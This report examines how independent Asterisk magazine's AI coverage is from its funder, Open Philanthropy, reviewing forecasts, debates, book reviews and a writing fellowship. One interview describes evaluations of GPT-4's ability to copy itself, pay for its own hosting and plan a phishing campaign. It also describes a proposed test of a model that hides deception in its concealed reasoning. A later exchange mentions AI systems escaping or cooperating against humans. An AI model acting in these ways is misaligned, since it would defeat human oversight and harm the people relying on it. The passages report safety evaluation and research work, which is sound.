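Asterisk devoted its third issue, *03*, to AI in June 2023, two months after Open Philanthropy awarded its second grant. The issue's fourteen pieces included a history of wrong guesses about when the Soviet Union would get the atomic bomb, an essay on how scientists misjudge animal minds, and a short story about love and chatbots. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger who wrote for the issue, introduced it to his readers in *"Through A Glass Darkly" In Asterisk Magazine*. He called Asterisk a "rationalist / effective altruist magazine" that was not always so focused on AI. Rationalists try to improve their own reasoning and often worry about AI, and their community overlaps with effective altruism.

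Asterisk's editors gave their own view in *Why Worry?*. AI systems had become more capable for a decade as developers trained them with more computing power, and the editors saw no reason for this to stop at human level. They thought that if the trend continued, people would build AI that matched or exceeded humans within the editors' lifetimes. They admitted that the trend might break, that very capable systems might have no goals of their own, and that politicians and executives might be careful about what they delegated to machines. They did not want to count on any of this. They thought an AI takeover was plausible, but wrote that they had "yet to be sold on any particular story of certain doom".

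The editors also listed some objections from critics, who asked why anyone should trust people who make a living by investing in AI, or by protecting others from it, not to exaggerate what it can do. The editors thought this concern made sense and said they did not accept everything the heads of AI companies claimed. Although the concern applied to their own finances, they did not mention that their main funder also paid for work on AI risk.

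One of the issue's interviews, *Crash Testing GPT-4*, was about how to tell whether an AI model is dangerous before its release. The interviewee, Beth Barnes, led ARC Evals, the team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that had tested OpenAI's GPT-4. She set the threshold for danger at the point where a model could plausibly copy itself to new servers and pay for its own hosting, assuming no human tried to stop it. She focused on AI takeover because most technologies need a person to decide to use them, which limits the damage, whereas a power-seeking AI could keep going by itself.

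Barnes's team imagined the easiest route to a takeover, picked out the hardest steps and asked GPT-4 to attempt them. When it failed, they considered whether slightly better tools would have helped, supplied the tools and tried again. GPT-4 had no good way to browse the web at the time, so a person carried out its browsing commands. Sometimes a person also chose the best of several answers or corrected invented facts, to estimate how well the model might do after further training. Barnes was impressed by how quickly GPT-4 understood this complicated arrangement, but it was less good at applying what it knew. For example, it could describe a phishing campaign in detail but planned to send the emails before building the fake website they would link to.

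Barnes did not think a model's good behaviour in tests was enough, because it might have learned only to tell people what they wanted to hear. She proposed training a model to be deceptive in its hidden reasoning and pleasant in its visible reasoning, then asking a lab to fix it while seeing only the visible reasoning. If the hidden deception survived, nobody should trust the lab's methods. She also wanted labs to pass a safety evaluation before building a much larger model, since using a dangerous model inside a company could be almost as risky as releasing it.

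ARC Evals later became METR, an independent organisation that has gone on to test newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Forecasting AI, and the funder's own forecast

Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* is the most relevant of the three articles to the question of independence, because he assessed a forecast that Open Philanthropy had produced. He compared the forecast with surveys of AI researchers and with predictions on Metaculus, a forecasting site.

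In 2016, Katja Grace asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. By 2023 their predictions looked very good. Of the milestones they got wrong, six arrived earlier than expected and six later. But when Grace repeated the survey in 2022, the predictions were poor. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the experts predicted, and none arrived on time or later. The experts expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker by 2027, but it had already reached that level in 2019. The answers also depended heavily on how the questions were worded. In the first survey, the median date for AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but when Grace asked about every occupation, it was 2138.

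Alexander suspected that many respondents were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable rather than working out a date. People who always say "about six years" will look brilliant or foolish depending on which of their predictions someone checks. Metaculus users did not do much better. They moved their date for general AI about 20 years earlier after GPT-3 came out, then about 15 years later for no clear reason, and then earlier again.

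Open Philanthropy's forecast came from its employee Ajeya Cotra. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI with the capacity of a human brain, how fast the cost would fall and how fast people's willingness to pay would rise. On average, her estimates had willingness to pay matching the cost in 2052. Two years later she moved her median to 2040. Alexander found her defence of the method convincing, and in one sense her model had done best of the three, but he did not consider this meaningful because she was grading her own estimates. He had hoped that an explicit model would be less affected by each year's news, but it was not.

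He concluded that all three methods were weak but better than nothing, and that society should plan for AI that can do anything a human can to arrive between 2033 and 2063, with a wide margin for error. AI has since improved at mathematics faster than the first survey suggested. In 2016 the experts expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, in 2051. In 2022 they expected it to do so in 2027. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

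### The debate about explosive growth

The AI issue also included a long debate about how very advanced AI would affect the economy. It was between Matt Clancy, an economist who was a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, and Tamay Besiroglu, who was associate director of Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. Clancy said on his podcast, New Things Under the Sun, that they had been asked to write the article, so the idea of a debate probably came from the editors. In *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, he said they wrote it in a shared document over a few months.

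In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, sustained for at least a decade. Output per person grew about 2% a year in the twentieth century, so the threshold is about 20% a year. At that rate, an economy grows sixfold in ten years, which would take roughly 90 years at 2%. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% if AI could do most or all human tasks, while Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

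Besiroglu relied on a standard theory in which output depends on capital, labour and ideas. Doubling capital and labour should double output, because people could copy every factory and office. But the doubling also allows more research, and any number of people can use a new idea at once, so output more than doubles. In the past, this feedback between growth and new ideas was limited by how fast people could have children. If AI can replace workers, a growing economy can build more AI instead.

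Clancy answered with a model of bottlenecks, in which inventing new technology takes many tasks and none can be skipped. If machines take over half of them, the other half still limits progress, though retrained workers can help with those tasks. The model also assumes that each task needs 1% more work every year because innovation keeps getting harder. Automating 1% of the tasks a year then frees just enough people to keep up, and growth stays at 2%. In this model, growth explodes only if automation speeds up a great deal or machines take over every task.

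Besiroglu thought both were likely. He estimated that with 75% of tasks automated, having ten times as many digital workers might have the same effect as doubling all human inputs, and companies could add digital workers by buying chips. He said the computing power used to train AI had doubled every six months for a decade, a roughly 100-million-fold increase. Doubling at that rate would give only about a millionfold increase, so one of the figures must be wrong. Clancy replied that this computing power had not yet raised economic growth.

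Clancy expected many small obstacles, including crops that take time to grow, drug trials, licensing rules and customers who want a human performer. Besiroglu thought AI could run many experiments in parallel or replace some with simulations, and that the potential profits would push governments to relax their rules. Clancy found these answers speculative. He added that the output of the sectors AI transformed most easily might become so cheap that those sectors made up little of the economy. Both men were discussing AI that could do most or all human tasks, so slow or fast growth in the years since 2023 would not settle the argument.

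The sceptic in this debate worked for Open Philanthropy, while Besiroglu cited Cotra's report for the funder to support his view that such AI was likely this century. This is some evidence that Open Philanthropy did not want Asterisk to promote a single position on AI.

### Cotra and Narayanan

In April 2025 Asterisk published a conversation between Cotra, by then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. Narayanan is one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI will suddenly transform the world. Open Philanthropy had also funded one of his projects at Princeton.

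In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan disagreed mainly about where AI can learn. Narayanan argued that a system for booking travel, for example, has to learn from rare failures in real organisations, where mistakes are expensive and people don't want to be test subjects, and that this limits how fast AI can spread. Cotra thought that systems might learn enough from games, code, simulations and work inside AI companies to handle unfamiliar tasks with little further practice. She worried that companies would use AI mostly to speed up AI research, and that the rest of the world would see only modest products until something far more capable arrived.

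They also disagreed about what to do beforehand. Narayanan thought society should assume that every model can escape and copy itself, and build defences against weak models before strong ones appear. He argued that safety measures that only try to prevent escape could leave people unprepared when they fail. Cotra replied that powerful AI systems might cooperate against humans, in which case people could not rely on some of them to control the others. She was unsure whether to restrict open models, which anyone can download, because safety researchers also benefit from them. Narayanan thought governments would lose legitimacy if they imposed heavy restrictions to address risks nobody had quantified.

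Cotra pressed Narayanan on a hypothetical trial in which AI helped high school students make smallpox. He preferred to screen the necessary materials, but accepted that some kind of pause could be justified if the evidence was compelling and the pause would keep the ability from attackers. They agreed that the world was badly prepared for pandemics even without AI, and that AI companies should be more open about how they use their systems internally. Narayanan said that evidence that companies were rapidly deferring to AI across many kinds of work would substantially change his views.

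Narayanan was also fairly optimistic about cybersecurity, but wanted regular contests between automated attackers and defenders to measure which side was ahead. His example was the Cyber Grand Challenge, a two-year competition in which automated systems had to defend themselves within seconds. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran it until 2016, and as far as he knew, nobody had repeated it.

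Cotra's biography below the conversation gave her job at Open Philanthropy but did not mention that Open Philanthropy also funded Asterisk or that it had supported Narayanan's work. In the growth debate, Asterisk likewise named Clancy's employer but not its grants to the magazine. Alexander described Open Philanthropy in the body of his article as a charitable foundation that tries to steer AI in a beneficial direction, and the article had no note about the grants either.

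Asterisk's promise to disclose its ties to funders may be newer than these articles, and the editors may not count an author's biography as a mention. But Alexander discussed the funder's research at length, and the editors could easily add a one-line note to the web page.

### Reviews of two movement books

The magazine published criticism of effective altruist ideas from its first issue. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who belongs to the movement, reviewed *What We Owe the Future*, in which the philosopher William MacAskill argues for longtermism. She wrote that the book had not convinced her that any of its proposals would matter over the enormous time scales it described. Abolishing slavery, one of MacAskill's main examples, was in her view a great achievement, but its benefits to people then alive and their descendants were enough to justify it. She wanted to know how many others had tried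 to shape the distant future and failed. She also noted that charities struggle to show that deworming tablets work, and that the effects of changing a society's values are much harder to measure.

Piper also thought MacAskill was wrong about AI. He put the chance of humans losing control of the future to AI this century at about 3% and was more worried that people would give powerful systems bad goals. She wrote that most longtermists working on AI feared that people would not know how to set the goals at all. If they were right, preventing extinction was more urgent than improving human values.

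Piper's review was real criticism of a leading figure, and she posted it on the movement's forum the day the issue came out. But she also wrote that she agreed with 99% of the worldview, and the work she preferred, on pandemics and dangerous AI, was what Open Philanthropy's Global Catastrophic Risks programme especially wanted to expand. An editor eager to please the funder could have published her review without much worry.

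Collier herself reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Its authors, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that building superintelligent AI with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In her review, *More Was Possible*, Collier wrote that she too was worried about superintelligent AI but thought the book argued its case badly. She accused Yudkowsky and Soares of presenting nearly the same theory as in 2008, although AI researchers had since adopted completely different methods. The two also argue that humanity gets only one chance to control superintelligence. Collier thought this required a sudden jump in AI ability, which they barely defended. She argued that if progress is continuous, people can learn from weaker systems first.

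In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms, who also works at MIRI, replied that the book's argument did not depend on a sudden jump. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth, which we might have only one chance to deflect even though earlier space missions would teach us a lot about how to do it. He wrote that current safety research was useful but insufficient. He also disputed Collier's claim that the book's limits on owning advanced chips would wreck the economy, since eight of the best chips cost more than $200,000 and few people would notice the rule.

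In the comments, Collier agreed that she had overstated the required jump, but still thought the book needed a large break between earlier systems and the first dangerous one. She would have accepted the claim that superintelligence posed an unacceptably high risk of killing everyone, but she objected to the book's certainty. Another commenter then accused her of misdescribing the book's fictional scenario. The web version of her review now includes Yudkowsky's objection to an earlier draft and her reason for disagreeing.

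### How wide the range was

In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) in its newsletter, a joint article by people with very different expectations about AI. Some had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and rapidly becomes superhuman. The others, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would spread gradually, like electricity or the internet. The article listed eleven points of agreement, including that nobody had solved the problem of making AI reliably follow human values, that AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret burst of AI progress inside a company would be dangerous.

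They also expected AI to soon match or beat experts on most existing tests but still fail at some ordinary tasks, such as reliably booking a flight. All of them thought AI able to do virtually everything people can would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* writers only barely agreed, since their median dates ranged from 2030 to 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect such AI any time soon.

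The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft, after a workshop where some of them had tried and failed to find strong short-term disagreements. Collier edited and published the article, which shows that she was willing to print sceptics of rapid AI progress, but not that she had sought them out for this piece.

Asterisk published criticism of longtermism, of Open Philanthropy's own AI forecast and of the most pessimistic views about AI, so a strict veto over these subjects is unlikely. But all of these writers think AI is very important, and most of their criticism is about how fast it will advance or which risks matter most. None of them asked whether Open Philanthropy spends its money well, or whether one couple's fortune should have so much influence over AI safety. Judging by the titles and summaries, the 2023 AI issue had no article on discrimination,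 privacy or copyright, although the editors said they were also worried about privacy and inequality.

The reasons may be innocent. Perhaps nobody offered a good article on those subjects, or the editors thought other magazines covered them well enough. There is no public record of articles the editors rejected or never commissioned. Finding out how often the magazine took each side would also require going through the whole archive, rather than a handful of pieces about AI. The effect on readers is even harder to judge, because even an excellent article may not change anyone's mind.

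### The AI blogging fellowship

In 2025 the editors also began training other people to write about AI. They thought much of the existing writing was shallow or insular, and that the best conversations took place in person and never reached the public. In the call for applications, *AI Blogging Fellowship*, they asked for 15 people who knew a subject well and felt they should start a blog. The programme ran remotely from 24 August to 6 October, alongside the fellows' other jobs. Each fellow was supposed to write three posts and attend two meetings a week, one with the whole group and one with a few people to criticise each other's drafts.

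The mentors had different backgrounds. Alexander's *Open Thread 391* lists Alexander himself; Dean Ball, then an AI policy adviser at the White House; Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI; and Sam Bowman of the AI company Anthropic. Jordan Schneider, who writes about China and technology, was also a mentor.

Of the $70,000 budget, $40,000 would pay Avital Morris, a writer and researcher, to develop and run the programme for ten weeks, and the rest was for the fellows' stipends. Asterisk set its minimum at $40,000, enough to pay Morris. Neel Nanda and Austin Chen covered the full amount. Chen, an enthusiastic supporter, also wished for an "Asterisk-quality magazine for AI safety itself", so even he did not think of Asterisk as mainly an AI safety magazine.

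The fellowship was closer to the funder's usual work than the articles were. Asterisk said in its application that AI policy organisations often asked its editors to recommend writers, and that the editors usually had nobody to suggest. They hoped to produce people who could fill such jobs, much as Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team tries to bring more people into work on AI risk. The editors wanted fellows who could write critically about AI safety but who also took the potential of transformative AI seriously, so someone who thought the subject was hype would probably not have been a good fit.

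More than 900 people applied for the 15 planned places in Asterisk's AI fellowship, according to Reletter's *Asterisk AI Fellows*, a directory entry for the programme's newsletter. The editors chose fellows from Hawaii to Dubai to write about subjects including law, military affairs, development economics, China, biosecurity and robotics. The entry, which seems to date from about November 2025, lists only four posts, all announcements by the organisers. This is a poor measure of how much the fellows wrote, because they may have published on their own blogs or on Asterisk's website instead.
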